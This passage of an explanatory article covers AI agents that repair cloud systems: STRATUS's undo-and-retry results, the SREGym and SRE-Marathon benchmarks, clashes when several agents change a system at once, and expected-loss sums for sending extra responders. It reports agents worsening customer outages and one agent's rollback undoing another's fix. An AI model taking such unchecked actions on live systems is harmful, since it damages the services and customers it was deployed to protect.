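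STRATUS solved far more problems when it could undo failed repairs before trying again. With agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it solved nine of 13 test problems this way. It solved three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs had apparently left the system harder to fix. Retrying took time, though, and STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem when it could both undo and retry.

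On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine, but in eight cases it succeeded because the test's artificial faults disappeared when it restarted the failing components. A restart would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. A later comparison used SREGym, a set of problems that several of STRATUS's creators helped develop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the problems, while the general programming agent Claude Code repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, Claude Code did better than STRATUS (76% against 61%).

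Chen and colleagues state that their rule assumes only one agent makes changes at a time. If A and B both made repairs at the shop and the severity rose, neither could tell whose repair had caused the rise. An agent that undid its own changes could also undo another agent's good repair. If A recorded the state of the whole shop at 02:01, B repaired the database at 02:03, and A restored the recorded state at 02:05, the database fault would return.

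### What benchmarks have tested

SREGym contains 90 problems, some with several faults at once, but each agent works on them alone. The agents repaired 40% to 79% of the faults, depending on the agent, the model and the disturbances. The harder SRE-Marathon injects about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment, and calls on the agent every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes. The faults ended by themselves after 4 to 12 minutes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of them before then. The tests used two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and cost under $8 a run, so stronger models might do better.

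In SRE-Marathon, four methods using Kimi K2.5 left customers with roughly 25% to 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. This is a good argument for being able to undo changes and for putting limits on each one, even when only one agent is on duty.

SRE-Marathon gives one agent a series of incidents, starting each session only after the last has ended, so it doesn't test the shop's situation, where many agents face the same incident. CoAgent's ten pairs come closer, but the researchers had to construct them because neither benchmark they drew on was designed for agents working at the same time. In the canary pair, each agent also had its own job. None of these tests sends one alert to several agents that could all handle it and counts how often no agent acts or two repairs clash. SREGym would be a good starting point for such a test, since it already checks whether the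 system has recovered.

There is even less evidence from real operations. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed research on the reliability of cloud systems, including those that AI agents run. Of the roughly 1,000 studies whose setting was clear, 16% used production data or real deployments. This figure is approximate because an AI model classified the studies from their abstracts.

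### How many responders to send

If collisions do little harm, the company may want to send two agents on purpose in case one fails. Suppose each responder fails with probability 0.1, a missed response causes a loss of 1,000, and each responder after the first adds a loss of 20. With one responder, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If failures are independent, two responders both fail with probability 0.01, so the expected loss is 10 + 20 = 30. A third responder reduces the chance of a miss to 0.001 but adds another 20, which brings the expected loss to 1 + 40 = 41, so two responders are best.

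Copies of one model don't fail independently. Suppose that half of each agent's failures come from causes that defeat every copy, such as a fault that the model doesn't understand. All the copies then fail together with probability 0.05. In the other 95% of incidents, each fails independently with probability 0.0526, which keeps its overall failure rate at 0.1. The chance that n copies all fail is

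0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526^n.

| Responders | Expected loss, independent failures | Expected loss, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 73 |
| 3 | 41 | 90 |

A second copy is still worth sending, but it saves only 27 instead of 70. The loss from missed responses can't fall below 50, however many copies respond. If more than about four-fifths of the failures are shared, even the second copy adds more loss than it prevents.

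A less reliable agent can therefore be a better second responder. Suppose the second responder runs on a different model that fails twice as often, with probability 0.2, but independently of the first. Both then fail with probability 0.02, and the expected loss is 40, compared with 73 for two copies of the better model.

Different models may share failures too. In one SREGym problem, a failing disk returned errors when programs tried to read files. Clark and colleagues ran STRATUS, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex three times each. All nine runs missed the disk fault and blamed the application or its users, even though Codex used a model from a different company. The researchers don't report how often failures coincide across all 90 problems, so the "half" in the calculation is an assumption. A company could estimate the real share by replaying old incidents with each model and counting how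 often the models fail on the same ones.

Any decision to add a responder also has to account for collisions. The shop's figures are 100 minutes lost for a missed response and five for a collision. If failures were independent, adding a second agent that always caused a collision would still reduce the expected loss from 10 minutes to 6. If half of the failures were shared, it would raise the loss slightly, to 10.3 minutes.

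Sending the second agent only after the first has failed is often cheaper than sending both at once. In the first example, the company would pay the extra 20 in only a tenth of incidents, so the expected loss would be 12 plus a tenth of the harm done by the delay. Sending both at once, at a loss of 30, is better only if the delay does more than 180 of harm.

Part of that delay is avoidable. If B makes its own diagnosis while A carries out the repair, B can take over without starting from the beginning.
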